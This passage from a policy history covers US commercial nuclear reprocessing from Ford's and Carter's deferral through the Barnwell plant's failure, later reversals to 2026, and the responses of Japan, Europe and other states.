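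Rossin replies that physical security and careful accounting could have prevented diversion, and that a state serious about building an arsenal would not choose plutonium from power reactors. Such plutonium contains more of the isotopes that release stray neutrons and heat, which make a weapon less predictable and harder to store. But he accepts that it can explode and that a desperate government might use it. The United States exploded a device made from such plutonium in 1962, and officials disclosed this on a limited basis in 1976.

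### Ford's condition

On 28 October 1976, five days before he lost the presidential election, Ford announced that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as an inevitable part of nuclear power. In the White House's *Nuclear Policy Statement* (1976), he said that reprocessing should wait for "sound reason to conclude that the world community can effectively overcome" the risks of proliferation.

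Ford's staff had revised the wording. A draft at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library called commercial reprocessing only neither necessary nor desirable "at this time". In *Latest Version of a Presidential Nuclear Statement*, White House aide Elliott described another draft that still argued for an American demonstration plant, possibly with foreign partners. In the published statement, Ford told the Energy Research and Development Administration, the government's energy agency, to design a programme for evaluating reprocessing. Other countries could take part, and international inspectors would have access.

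He also ordered the agency to stop assuming that reprocessing would go ahead, to encourage more storage for used fuel, and to look for ways to get energy from that fuel without separating the plutonium. He asked all countries to stop transferring reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years.

Ford's condition resembles a relaxation condition, which parties agree in advance for loosening or ending a restriction, but Ford had not agreed it with anyone. He did not say how to decide whether the world had overcome the risks, or who would decide. An American company could do almost nothing to satisfy the condition, since it depended mainly on foreign governments' actions. The evaluation programme was the most useful part of the plan for anyone hoping to reverse it later, because it was meant to produce the information needed to decide whether to do so.

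### Carter's seven decisions

Jimmy Carter had also campaigned on controlling nuclear fuels. On 7 April 1977, less than three months after taking office, he announced seven decisions, which appear in Carter's *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977):

1. The United States would "defer indefinitely" the commercial reprocessing and recycling of plutonium. Barnwell would get no federal money or encouragement to open as a reprocessing plant.
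2. The government would favour other designs of breeder reactor and put back the date for using breeders commercially.
3. It would shift research money towards fuel cycles that give no direct access to weapons material.
4. It would expand American uranium enrichment.
5. It would ask Congress for the power to offer other countries guaranteed fuel contracts.
6. It would keep its embargo on exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology.
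7. It would go on negotiating with suppliers and customers, and explore an international study of alternative fuel cycles.

The second decision removed much of the reason for reprocessing, because breeders were to have been the main users of separated plutonium. Expanded enrichment and guaranteed contracts would supply foreign customers with fuel, reducing their need to separate plutonium themselves. The international study became the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), which took over the role Ford had given his evaluation programme.

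In his spoken remarks that day, recorded in the White House's *Nuclear Power Policy* (1977), Carter said that the United States had no authority to make other countries follow its policy. He said he was not trying to impose its will on Japan, France, Britain and Germany, which already had reprocessing plants and lacked the supplies of other fuels that the United States had.

Carter's reasoning went beyond Ford's. Ford had said that nuclear power could grow even if reprocessing proved unacceptable, but his condition for resuming reprocessing was about proliferation. Carter said that American experience had shown that a nuclear industry could be viable and economic without reprocessing. If so, solving the proliferation problem would not by itself be a reason to resume.

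This drew on the work of a panel organised by the Ford Foundation and the MITRE Corporation, which had advised Carter. According to Rossin, the panel found little economic benefit in reprocessing, and its models suggested that a delay of ten, twenty or even thirty years would do little harm to the economy over a century. This is close to the argument for option value, since waiting appeared to cost little and more information was expected. Rossin objects that the panel discounted future costs heavily. He also thinks it misunderstood the utilities, which cared less about small savings on fuel than about disposing of waste and supplying future breeders. A low estimate of the cost of delay also presumably depends on the companies and their engineers still being there when the delay ends.

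### What held the deferral in place

Carter's announcement was a statement of policy, although Rossin calls it an executive order. It did not forbid any company to reprocess, so the government had to use other instruments to defer reprocessing.

The simplest way to defer reprocessing was to withhold federal support, which Carter could do without asking Congress. A successor could restore encouragement with another statement, although funding would require an appropriation. Barnwell's owners could still seek private finance, but lenders might be reluctant to back a plant that the government didn't want and had not licensed.

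On 5 November 1977 Carter vetoed S. 1811, a bill authorising the Energy Department's civilian programmes. In the White House's *Veto—S. 1811* (1977), he objected mainly to the Clinch River breeder in Tennessee, whose estimated cost had risen from $450 million to more than $2.2 billion. He also objected to a requirement that the government recommend within six months whether to buy or operate the Barnwell reprocessing plant. The veto did not determine whether Barnwell opened, because signing the bill would not have opened it. The Congressional Research Service therefore overstates the effect on reprocessing when it credits the veto, more than the April statement, with blocking the authority needed for a breeder and a reprocessing plant.

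The veto could also be easily undone. Congress could pass a similar bill the next year, and a president who disagreed with Carter would only have to sign it. In July the Senate had voted 49 to 38 against an amendment that aimed to end the breeder project, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 275* (1977), so Carter was opposing a majority there.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had more power to stop Barnwell, because the plant could not operate without its licence. In May 1977 the commission asked Carter how its proceedings fitted his policy. His adviser Stuart Eizenstat replied in October that the commission should end the proceedings and allow mixed-oxide fuel in reactors only in small experimental quantities. On 23 December the commission ended GESMO and most of the related licensing cases, including Barnwell's. It promised to reconsider once studies of alternative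 fuel cycles were complete, which it expected to take about two years.

Westinghouse, Allied-General and several pro-nuclear groups sued. The Third Circuit upheld the commission's order in *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979) and described it as a moratorium on making decisions. The commission had justified the order by saying that it owed the president substantial deference on foreign policy, and that continuing hearings would be wasteful when new studies might force it to redo much of the work. It stressed that it had not decided the merits of recycling plutonium.

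A new president could remove the first reason by changing the policy, but he could not order the commission, an independent body, to license Barnwell. The commission would have to reopen its proceedings, finish the environmental study and decide each application, probably with opponents challenging it in court at every stage. Undoing this order would therefore take much longer than undoing Carter's statement.

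The end of INFCE prompted the commission to begin its second look. On 2 May 1980, the commission's chairman, Ahearne (1980), wrote to Eizenstat to ask whether the study or later events had changed the administration's policy, and whether the administration wanted GESMO reopened. The commission wanted to know the president's view before deciding anything.

The most durable measure was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Congress passed and the president signed in March 1978. Repealing it would require a majority in both houses. But the Act set conditions only for nuclear exports, including a requirement that foreign customers obtain American consent before reprocessing fuel supplied by the United States. It did not prohibit domestic reprocessing, so a later president could support the Barnwell plant without changing the Act.

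### What the United States kept

The deferral applied only to plutonium from civil power, and the weapons programme continued to produce its own. According to the Department of Energy, plutonium production ended at Hanford in January 1987 and at Savannah River in South Carolina in 1988. Military reprocessing continued until 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service. For fifteen years after Carter's announcement, the government therefore still employed people who could run a reprocessing plant, and Hanford had a plant that used the same basic chemical method as West Valley. This preserved some of the skill but did not help private companies get the licences, customers and loans they needed.

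Research also continued. In his veto message, Carter promised to keep working on the liquid-metal breeder, other breeder designs and advanced non-breeder reactors, and said that this research did not depend on the bill. He wanted to avoid building a large plant too early, but he left the laboratories able to improve on its design.

The used fuel may have been the most important thing to survive the deferral. Neither Ford nor Carter ordered the utilities to destroy or bury it. Ford had asked for more storage, and he wanted a future waste repository to accept either whole fuel assemblies or solidified reprocessing waste, so that the country could build the repository before deciding whether to reprocess. Twenty years after Carter's decision, Rossin wrote that American used fuel was still at the power plants that had produced it.

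Most of the plutonium in spent fuel decays very slowly. Plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers prefer, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so more than 99 per cent of it remains after a century. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which account for much of the fuel's dangerous radiation, have half-lives of about thirty years, so only about a tenth of them remains after the same period. As the radiation falls, the fuel becomes easier to reprocess, but also easier to steal from or misuse, and the protection behind the spent fuel standard slowly weakens. The fuel loses some value in storage because plutonium-241, which reactors can also burn, has a half-life of fourteen years, and more than three quarters of it is gone after thirty years.

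### Neither a ban nor a date

Under the deferral, companies needed a licence for commercial reprocessing, as they always had, but the commission had stopped considering whether to grant one. When Reagan reversed the policy in 1981, he spoke of lifting an "indefinite ban". The phrase is misleading because the deferral had not outlawed commercial reprocessing or taken away a right that companies once had.

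"Indefinitely" did not mean permanently either. Carter could have set a date for resuming reprocessing, or kept Ford's condition and said how he would judge whether it had been met. He did neither, which left him free to respond to whatever INFCE found. The commission's two-year period was the closest thing to a deadline, but the commission had promised only to reconsider, and could still refuse.

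This freedom helped Carter but made planning difficult for Barnwell's owners, who had to decide how long to keep paying for a nearly finished plant without knowing whether the wait would last a few years or decades. Under a permanent ban, they would have known to write off the plant. With a firm end date, they could have worked out whether it was worth maintaining until then.

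## Why did lifting the deferral not bring reprocessing back?

Barnwell's owners had waited four and a half years when President Reagan lifted what he called the ban on commercial reprocessing on 8 October 1981. On 15 October the Allied Corporation, one of the companies behind the plant, wrote to the energy secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service, Allied had become convinced that reprocessing was commercially impracticable and that the project could not proceed on a private basis, so it stopped.

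### What Reagan offered

In his statement (Reagan Library, 1981), Reagan promised a consistent long-term policy and fewer regulatory obstacles, and he ordered the completion of the Clinch River breeder, which would use plutonium. But he wanted private companies to take the lead in reprocessing, and he offered them no money. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan expected to lift nuclear-recycling curb*, a leaked draft had pledged to make reprocessing profitable by having the government buy the plutonium for its breeder programme. In the final statement, Reagan asked only for a study of whether such purchases were feasible, at a price no higher than the government's own cost of making plutonium.

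Energy Department officials worked on the question for almost three years. *Economics of Reprocessing* (Laughon and Goodman, 1984) describes how the officials calculated the after-tax return from running Barnwell under various scenarios. The breeder programme was too small a customer for the plant's plutonium in any case. Barnwell was designed to process 1,500 tonnes of used fuel a year, and because plutonium makes up about one per cent of used fuel, it would have produced some 15 tonnes of plutonium annually. Congress's auditors reported in *Status And Commercial Potential Of The Barnwell Nuclear Fuel Plant* (GAO, 1984) that this was far more than the programme needed. In 1983 Congress stopped funding the Clinch River breeder reactor.

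The administration turned down other ways of helping, according to Judge Yannello in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, the owners' later lawsuit. It considered buying Barnwell inappropriate, although the owners and the government had been discussing a sale since 1980. It rejected a 1983 proposal from the engineering firm Bechtel to run the plant with the government as a demonstration. The Energy Department, which was about to take charge of the utilities' used fuel, declined to give them credit for having it reprocessed.

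Lifting the deferral did not fully restore permission either. Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO they had no plans to finish GESMO, the study of plutonium fuel, because no company had shown a need for it. Companies told GAO they would not seriously consider a new plant until they knew whether reactors could use the plutonium. Finishing the study would have taken about three years. The commission's staff would have needed at least two years to review Barnwell, with public hearings to follow. One group had already set aside money to fight the plant. Barnwell's owners never asked the commission to reopen their case.

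### The price of finishing Barnwell

The owners described Barnwell as nearly complete in 1977, and in one sense it was, since they had built the part that separates uranium and plutonium from waste. But they had not built the facility that would turn liquid plutonium into a solid, or the one that would solidify the radioactive waste. These were expensive, as the owners' own estimates, which GAO published, make clear:

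| Part of the plant | Value of what existed | Cost to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Used-fuel storage | 47 | 3 |
| Separation | 355 | 24 |
| Uranium conversion | 43 | 5 |
| Plutonium conversion | 20 | 175 |
| Waste solidification and handling | 22 | 345 |
| Other | – | 153 |
| Total | 487 | 705 |

The figures are in millions of 1982 dollars. The plant was only about two fifths finished, measured by cost. The owners thought they could have it running in six years, while others in the industry expected it to take eight to ten.

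Once completed, the plant would have lost money. Bechtel valued the uranium and plutonium in a kilogram of used fuel at $340 in 1979 but at less than $240 by September 1983, largely because natural uranium had fallen from $43 a pound to under $25. The owners expected to charge between $300 and $350 to reprocess that kilogram. At full capacity, reprocessing charges would have exceeded the value of the recovered material by at least $90 million a year at the lower charge and $165 million at the higher one. If the commission had refused to allow plutonium fuel, the value would have come from the uranium alone, at less than $100 per kilogram of used fuel.

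Uranium was cheap because the country had built far fewer reactors than planners expected. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast between 885 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, enough to exhaust the domestic uranium that was worth mining. By 1983 the Energy Department's forecast was 132 gigawatts. Utilities had cancelled more than fifty nuclear plants since 1975, mainly because they expected to sell less electricity and had trouble raising money, and the deferral had little to do with either problem.

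### The owners' lawsuit

In March 1983 the owners sued the government for $500 million, arguing that it had taken their plant without paying for it. They said officials had spent twenty years coaxing companies into reprocessing. The Atomic Energy Commission had suggested partners for the venture and supplied land from its Savannah River site. It had also hired Allied to manage a government plant in Idaho to give the company experience. For the purposes of the argument, the government accepted that it had vigorously encouraged the owners and had used domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in talks with other countries.

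Yannello dismissed the claim as premature because the owners had never pressed the commission for a final decision. He added that they would have lost anyway, because they had built the plant under a law that let the commission refuse a licence on national security grounds, and since they would have kept any profits, they had to bear the loss. In February 1988 an appeals court agreed that the government had taken nothing from the owners and ordered him to dismiss the case for good, according to the Justice Department's *Brief For The United States In Opposition* (1988). The court called the official encouragement "jawboning", not a promise. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

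The rulings saved the government $500 million, but they also gave anyone considering a second plant reason to expect to bear the loss if policy changed again. Companies had already told GAO that they wanted protection against this risk before investing. GAO said that such protection could mean reprocessing was no longer a strictly commercial venture.

### Was the industry going to fail anyway?

Many people in the industry blamed Carter. Frontline's *Presidential Actions* presents their argument that the industry had lost all its remaining momentum by the time Reagan changed the policy, and that nobody has made a serious effort to revive commercial reprocessing since.

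The earlier plant failures are evidence against this, because companies were leaving before any president deferred reprocessing. General Electric had already given up, and Nuclear Fuel Services announced a month before Ford's statement that it was leaving West Valley, because meeting federal rules, including stricter earthquake standards, would have cost over $500 million. But Exxon still wanted to build a plant in 1976, and many studies before 1980 found reprocessing economical. One of those was by Barnwell's owners, but others came from government laboratories.

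Allied's letter shows that Barnwell's owners gave up in October 1981, a week after Reagan's statement. The plant was not in poor condition then. GAO's *Usefulness of Federally Funded Activities at the Barnwell Nuclear Fuel Plant* (1983) records that the government had been paying for research and maintenance there and for keeping staff, which helped preserve the plant and its skills. Decay during the deferral therefore cannot explain the owners' decision, although lost staff and equipment did make later attempts harder.

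That leaves poor economics and the fear of another reversal, which are difficult to separate. Insurance that paid companies only if a later government stopped them, while leaving them exposed to the price of uranium, would have been one test. If they had then gone ahead, that would have shown that fear was the main obstacle. Nobody offered such insurance, and although Bechtel's proposal came closest, its joint venture would have shared both risks. The two causes also overlap because lenders charge more when policy is uncertain, and some of the $300 to $350 may reflect those higher borrowing costs.

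Price still looks like the larger cause. GAO concluded that even favourable answers to all of the industry's questions would not necessarily have led anyone to finish Barnwell. The owners' estimate also assumed that the plant would work well. Barnwell was larger than any commercial plant yet built, some of its equipment had not been extensively tested at that scale, and repair crews might have had to wait a long time before parts of it were safe to enter. GAO found no fundamental flaw, but West Valley had fallen far short of its nominal capacity, and a similar shortfall at Barnwell would have made each kilogram much more expensive to reprocess.

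If Ford and Carter had never intervened, the commission would still have had to finish GESMO, and the owners would still have had to build the two missing facilities. If that had taken the six years they later estimated, Barnwell would have opened in about 1983, when uranium cost less than $25 a pound, and it would probably have lost money. But companies often keep a loss-making plant open once they have paid for it, as long as its income covers the running costs. The United States might then have had an unprofitable plant with a trained workforce, and perhaps a subsidy. The deferral may therefore have prevented a weak industry that would have been easier to revive, though it probably did not prevent a healthy one.

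### How quickly Barnwell decayed

After the deferral, GAO's *An Evaluation Of Federal Support Of The Barnwell Reprocessing Plant* advised the government to keep funding short-term research there until the international study of fuel cycles ended. The study ended in 1980, and the funding continued until July 1983. The owners closed the plant on 31 December. Within three months, GAO reported that they had dismissed almost all of the technical staff, stopped maintenance and sold equipment such as boilers and compressors. Replacing the equipment would have cost only about $20 million, but a company representative thought the closure had added two or three years to the time needed to open the plant.

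Suppliers also lost their investments. NL Industries had built an elaborate fleet to carry used fuel to Barnwell, and Judge Nichols (1988) noted in *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* that the fleet became useless. A future plant would need a similar fleet, and the company that built the first one had just lost money on it.

Keeping Barnwell ready would have been expensive, though. The government spent about $89 million there over five years, roughly $18 million a year. At that rate, maintaining the plant from its closure to the end of 2026 would have cost about $765 million in dollars of the time, more than one and a half times what the existing plant was worth. The government's spending included research, so upkeep alone would have cost less, but nobody wanted the plant for more than forty years.

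### Later reversals

In July 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would no longer produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons. That December his energy secretary permanently closed Hanford's reprocessing plant, one of the few places where Americans had reprocessed fuel on a large scale. Bush also stopped the Long Island Power Authority from sending the barely used fuel from its closed Shoreham reactor to a French company for reprocessing.

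Under Bill Clinton's policy of September 1993, the United States did not encourage the civil use of plutonium and would not itself reprocess for power or weapons. He kept existing commitments to Western Europe and Japan. Like Carter, he did not outlaw private reprocessing.

George W. Bush reversed this. His 2001 energy policy recommended looking at cleaner forms of reprocessing that would make it harder to divert material to weapons, and in 2006 the Energy Department was promoting them through the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. The department planned to demonstrate a new separation process by 2011. In 2007 it offered four groups of companies up to $16 million for studies, and another $20 million to study possible sites. The partnership had twenty member countries by the end of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Obama administration ended the domestic programme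 in 2009, two years before the demonstration was due.

The government also tried to use plutonium it had already separated. In 2007 it began building a plant at Savannah River, near Barnwell, to turn surplus weapons plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel. The estimated cost rose from about $5 billion to about $17 billion, and the Energy Department cancelled the unfinished plant in 2018. It decided to dilute the plutonium and bury it in New Mexico instead.

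These reversals make the industry's fears in the early 1980s look reasonable. If a company had resumed work on Barnwell in 1981 and taken ten years to finish it, the plant would have opened in 1991, a year before Bush's decisions and two years before Clinton's. Neither president would necessarily have closed it, but the owners could hardly have counted on help when it lost money.

### The attempt that began in 2025

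In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting and burying surplus plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to have companies use the plutonium as fuel. That month he also told the department to evaluate reprocessing. On 27 May 2026 the department began negotiating with Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear over nearly 20 tonnes of plutonium (Department of Energy, 2026). The companies would pay to design, build, run and dismantle the facilities that process it.

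These talks are weak evidence of whether reprocessing can be profitable, since the government separated this plutonium long ago. The quantity is also small, about what Barnwell would have produced in sixteen months at full capacity. If the companies succeed, they will create customers for plutonium, which Barnwell never had. They could also show that a company with free access to surplus plutonium does not need a reprocessing plant for some years.

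Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, reports several experts' objections. No operating US reactor is built to run on plutonium fuel. Scott Roecker of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the French government subsidises reprocessing and that Japan has spent billions on it without starting operations. Daniel Speyer, an engineer at New York University, doubts that start-ups could store plutonium safely. The Energy Department replies that the programme will attract private money and encourage new recycling technology, and one of its officials calls used fuel an "immense, untapped energy resource".

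The official is right about the energy, but most of it is in uranium that ordinary reactors cannot use efficiently. GAO estimated that breeders combined with reprocessing could get about seventy times as much energy from uranium as ordinary reactors do, but the United States has no commercial breeders. Even with reprocessing, the country would need a waste repository, because about 4 per cent of used fuel is highly radioactive waste that requires disposal.

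The department's larger plan is for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses, which could combine enrichment, fuel manufacture, reprocessing and waste disposal. It received 28 applications from 26 states, and on 28 July 2026 it named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) suggests that the campuses could attract up to $50 billion of investment. That figure covers everything the campuses might contain, so it is not an estimate of what a reprocessing plant would cost.

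On 1 December the department chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to start drafting host agreements. No agreement was final, and talks with Idaho were continuing, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026). Idaho's governor has called disposing of used fuel above the state's main aquifer "a nonstarter". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says he has no confidence in the department's oversight. Oklahoma expects private companies to pay for its campus, but KGOU reports that it is unclear whether newly elected lawmakers will support the legislation the project needs.

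### What would it cost to start again?

Barnwell is still standing. Lee and Little walked through it in September 2025 for South Carolina's nuclear advisory council. In *Inspection and Current Status of the Cancelled Barnwell Nuclear Fuel Plant* (2025), they report largely sound concrete, pits lined with stainless steel, and a control room with analogue instruments and a dial telephone. A company that trains police officers now leases the main building. Lee and Little recommend the site for reprocessing and think several hundred workers could refit the building in about two years.

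Their estimate is hard to accept as a date for reprocessing fuel, though two years might be enough to make the plant's shell usable. They relied on a visual inspection, and they describe the plant as completed and previously licensed to reprocess, but the owners never built two of its main facilities and never got an operating licence. In 1983, when the plant still had staff and working equipment, the owners thought they needed six years.

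Based on the 1982 figures, a whole new plant would cost roughly $4 billion today. Barnwell would have cost about $1.2 billion in total, and consumer prices have since risen to about 3.4 times their 1982 level. This estimate is probably too low. GAO warned that the waste facility would be the first of its size and might exceed its budget, and the owners had left out a system for capturing radioactive krypton gas that could have added $100 million. If a new plant overran as badly as the mixed-oxide plant did, it would cost about $14 billion. These estimates suggest that the capability could be recovered, but that the cost is uncertain.

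Running the plant would cost more than building it. Lee and Little put the country's used fuel at more than 90,000 tonnes. A plant of Barnwell's size would need sixty years to reprocess that much, and reactors add about 2,000 tonnes a year, more than the plant could reprocess. At the charge Barnwell's owners expected in 1983, adjusted for inflation, reprocessing the existing fuel would cost about $90 billion to $110 billion, less whatever the uranium and plutonium sold for. The government already pays utilities more than $750 million a year because it has not taken their fuel away, and Lee and Little cite an official estimate that this liability could reach $44.5 billion. Even if reprocessing ended those payments, the savings would cover less than half the bill.

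Restarting reprocessing would also take a long time. The industry estimated that Barnwell would take six to ten years, when most of the separation plant was already built and people who knew how to run it still worked there. A new plant would also need legislation, a site, a licence, and customers. Ten years from the start of work seems optimistic, and a company that began in 2027 would face three presidential elections before the plant opened.

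## Did other countries follow the American example?

In early 1977, State Department officials advised that how the United States treated its own reprocessing plants would be its clearest signal to other countries, according to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018). If they were right, other governments should have slowed down after Carter's announcement, even where the United States could not force them to.

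### The international evaluation

Carter hoped that INFCE, the international study of fuel cycles, would win other governments over. Forty countries sent delegates to the opening conference in Washington in October 1977, and 66 were taking part by the end. Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* reports that the working groups met 134 times and produced most of the study's some 25,000 pages of reports. The delegates agreed at the start that this would be a technical study, not a negotiation, and that its results would not bind the participants. These terms made it easy for governments to join but prevented the United States from turning a favourable finding into an obligation.

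Countries volunteered to chair the eight working groups. Japan and Britain, which wanted to expand reprocessing, chaired the group that studied it. Belgium, Italy and the Soviet Union chaired the group on breeders. The United States, South Korea and Romania chaired the group on alternative fuel cycles.

INFCE participants mostly agreed with the American view on economics. Hanrahan (1980) told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* that participants thought used fuel could be stored safely for long periods and that burying it without reprocessing looked realistic. They expected plutonium recycling in ordinary reactors to save little money at best. But some governments wanted to recycle anyway, because they did not trust foreign uranium supplies or thought voters would demand reprocessing before accepting a waste site.

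The participants found no technical solution to proliferation. Engineers could leave uranium mixed with the plutonium or add something highly radioactive to it, but this would do much less to stop a government that owned the plant than to stop thieves. The participants put more faith in inspections and in plants that several countries would own jointly. They also agreed that countries with large electricity grids and advanced nuclear programmes should keep the breeder option open. Vance and Smith (1980) told Carter in *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond* that where opinions differed, usually only a small minority shared the American one.

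The evaluation's forecasts strengthened the case for breeders. They put nuclear capacity outside the communist countries at between 850 and 1,200 gigawatts by 2000, while the American Energy Department expected 550 to 750. Capacity in 2000 was about 350 gigawatts for the whole world. Gerard Smith, Carter's nonproliferation envoy, said at the time that the evaluation's figures were much too high, but he could not prove it in 1980. The evidence that would have settled the argument came from reactor orders and uranium prices over the next twenty years.

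### The bargain over Tokai

Carter made his first exception before the evaluation had opened. Japan had just finished a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai, which had cost over $200 million. According to the State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, the United States had urged Japan in the late 1960s to build the plant. Japan needed American permission to start it because it would reprocess American-supplied fuel.

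Costello (2003), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, uses declassified papers to describe the negotiations. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the plant a matter of life and death for Japan. His envoy, Ryukichi Imai, argued that Japan had followed American guidance in building it and that a sudden reversal would cause distrust. In another conversation, Imai conceded that plutonium was not yet an economic fuel, but he wanted Japan to keep developing the technology. Vice President Walter Mondale had told Fukuda that reprocessing plants were "simply bomb factories", which did not help the talks.

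American officials looked for a technical compromise and considered changing Tokai so that it would never produce pure plutonium. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out that a country with a suitable facility could separate the plutonium from the mixture, possibly within days. Ambassador Mike Mansfield warned that further delay would do lasting damage to the alliance, and The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) credits him with changing Carter's mind. In August, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told Carter that Tokai was bound to look like an exception and that the question was how to make one with as little damage as possible.

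Under the September 1977 agreement, Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years. In return, it postponed a plant for converting the plutonium into a form reactors could use, and promised to consult the United States before taking major steps towards a second, larger reprocessing plant. According to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, it also accepted that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors was not ready for commercial use.

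The two governments extended the agreement more than once. By November 1980 Japan had reprocessed about 79 tonnes and expected to reach the limit early in 1981. The State Department's *Tokai-Mura Negotiations Text of Notes* (1981) records that the United States then allowed another 50 tons in exchange for a promise to take no steps towards a new plant before 1 June 1981, a delay of less than five months. Meanwhile, Tokai's staff were gaining experience, which made it harder to argue that Japan should stop.

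Gerald Oplinger of the National Security Council warned that the reprocessing plants then planned around the world would produce far more plutonium than breeder research needed. Japan's own atomic energy research institute concluded that the country did not need the second plant, but the government went ahead with it at Rokkasho, in the north. Construction began in 1993, and the owner originally planned to finish in 1997. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a nuclear-news repost of a Japan Times article, reports that the plant was still incomplete in September 2026 after repeated postponements. Japan also had not chosen a burial site for the waste.

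Monju, the breeder reactor that was supposed to justify Japan's reprocessing program, ran for about 250 days in more than twenty years, and in 2016 the government decided to dismantle it. A year later Japan owned 48 tons of separated plutonium, about 11 of them in Japan, and had no clear plan for using it. In 2018 it promised to reduce the stock. That will be difficult if the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which is designed to separate up to 8 tons of plutonium a year, ever runs at full capacity.

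### The European plants

Western Europe was a clearer test of the American example's influence, because the United States had no right to stop Euratom, the European atomic energy community, from reprocessing American-supplied fuel. France, Britain and West Germany all continued to reprocess fuel.

France still reprocesses at La Hague, although it closed its large breeder reactor, Superphénix, in the late 1990s. Britain opened a large reprocessing plant in 1994, shut it in 2018 when orders ran out, and stopped reprocessing in 2022. German utilities abandoned a half-built plant at Wackersdorf in 1989, after years of protest and after French reprocessing began to look cheaper. They kept sending spent fuel abroad until a German law stopped new shipments in 2005.

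Two of America's three main European allies eventually gave up reprocessing, but at least twelve years after Carter's announcement and for their own reasons. The American deferral may have given German protesters an argument. There is little sign that it influenced the British decision, which was mainly due to a lack of customers.

### Keeny and Rossin

Spurgeon Keeny, who had chaired the Ford Foundation panel that recommended the deferral, argued twenty years later in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that events had proved it right. Uranium cost about $12 a pound, which he put at less than a tenth of the inflation-adjusted price at the time of the study. No American utility had ordered a new reactor in those two decades. He blamed continued reprocessing abroad on subsidies, institutional inertia and a fixation on the breeder reactor. But he admitted that the United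 States had moved too quickly and had found itself largely isolated at the evaluation.

Rossin thought that the industry had lost three years to the evaluation and that it had changed no minds abroad. Some European leaders suspected that the United States, with its large reserves of coal, oil and gas, was trying to weaken competing nuclear industries. Rossin thought the US government should have offered to reprocess other countries' fuel, as Britain and France did, so that countries in unstable regions had less reason to build their own plants.

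Keeny and Rossin agree that the American example failed to persuade the main allies. Keeny is judging his own advice, but the uranium price supports his economic argument. It shows that waiting cost the United States little, though not that waiting influenced anyone. Rossin's alternative is attractive, but it needed a working American plant, and Barnwell would probably have lost money. The government would also have had to decide whether to return the separated plutonium to customers.

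The deferral may have persuaded so few people partly because the United States gave up little by it. As Vance and Smith noted when they compared Barnwell with foreign plants, the United States already had plenty of plutonium for its breeder research. Japan, which depended on the Middle East for three quarters of its energy by the State Department's estimate, would have given up much more by doing the same. The American example was therefore little evidence that other countries could manage without reprocessing. The main foreign complaints were about energy supplies and unequal treatment, so even a permanent American ban might not have changed many minds.

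### Pressure and its limits

The American government had more success with countries that depended on it. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant in January 1976, and Taiwan promised that September to stop its reprocessing work. Both countries relied on American military protection and nuclear supplies. They gave way before President Ford's statement in October, when Barnwell was still under construction and the United States had not yet set an example. The United States had to keep pressing Taiwan, where scientists resumed secret work, and it forced the closure of a research reactor there in 1988.

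Pakistan and Brazil were harder to stop. In 1978, under heavy American pressure, France withdrew from its contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. But Pakistan was already working on enrichment, using centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. West Germany refused to cancel its 1975 deal with Brazil. Financial and technical problems held back most of that programme, and it never produced a commercial reprocessing plant, but the Brazilian navy developed enrichment in secret. Blocking reprocessing therefore still left enrichment as a route to a bomb, as Rossin had complained.

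The strongest evidence that other countries followed the American example concerns exports. France announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in June 1977. American diplomats would have found it awkward to ask for this while encouraging Barnwell to open. But India's nuclear test and secret talks among the supplier countries also encouraged export limits, and we probably can't separate their effects from that of the American example.

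American pressure also had drawbacks. Vance and Smith reported that by 1980 other governments saw the United States as an unreliable supplier. Almost all of them disliked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which had imposed new conditions on existing customers, and many said that the uncertainty was encouraging countries to build their own fuel plants. The Act seemed to inconvenience countries that raised no proliferation concerns and to have little effect on those that did.

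### Permission as a restraint

The Act relied on consent rights over the reprocessing of American-supplied fuel. American officials may agree to a customer's request only if reprocessing would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. If the reprocessing would take place in a country without nuclear weapons, they must give the most weight to whether they would have timely warning of a diversion, which makes the response window part of the law.

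Consent rights are a flexible kind of restraint because the United States can refuse one year and agree the next without either side dismantling anything. But the customer has to plan reactors and waste storage around a decision that the United States may change. By early 1980 the United States held these rights over five countries with plans to reprocess soon: India, Japan, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. It had not refused any requests. The threat of refusal may have discouraged some countries from asking, but Vance and Smith worried more about the resentment it caused and about the lack of any such right over Euratom. They proposed giving the advanced countries permission to reprocess for breeder research for several years at a time.

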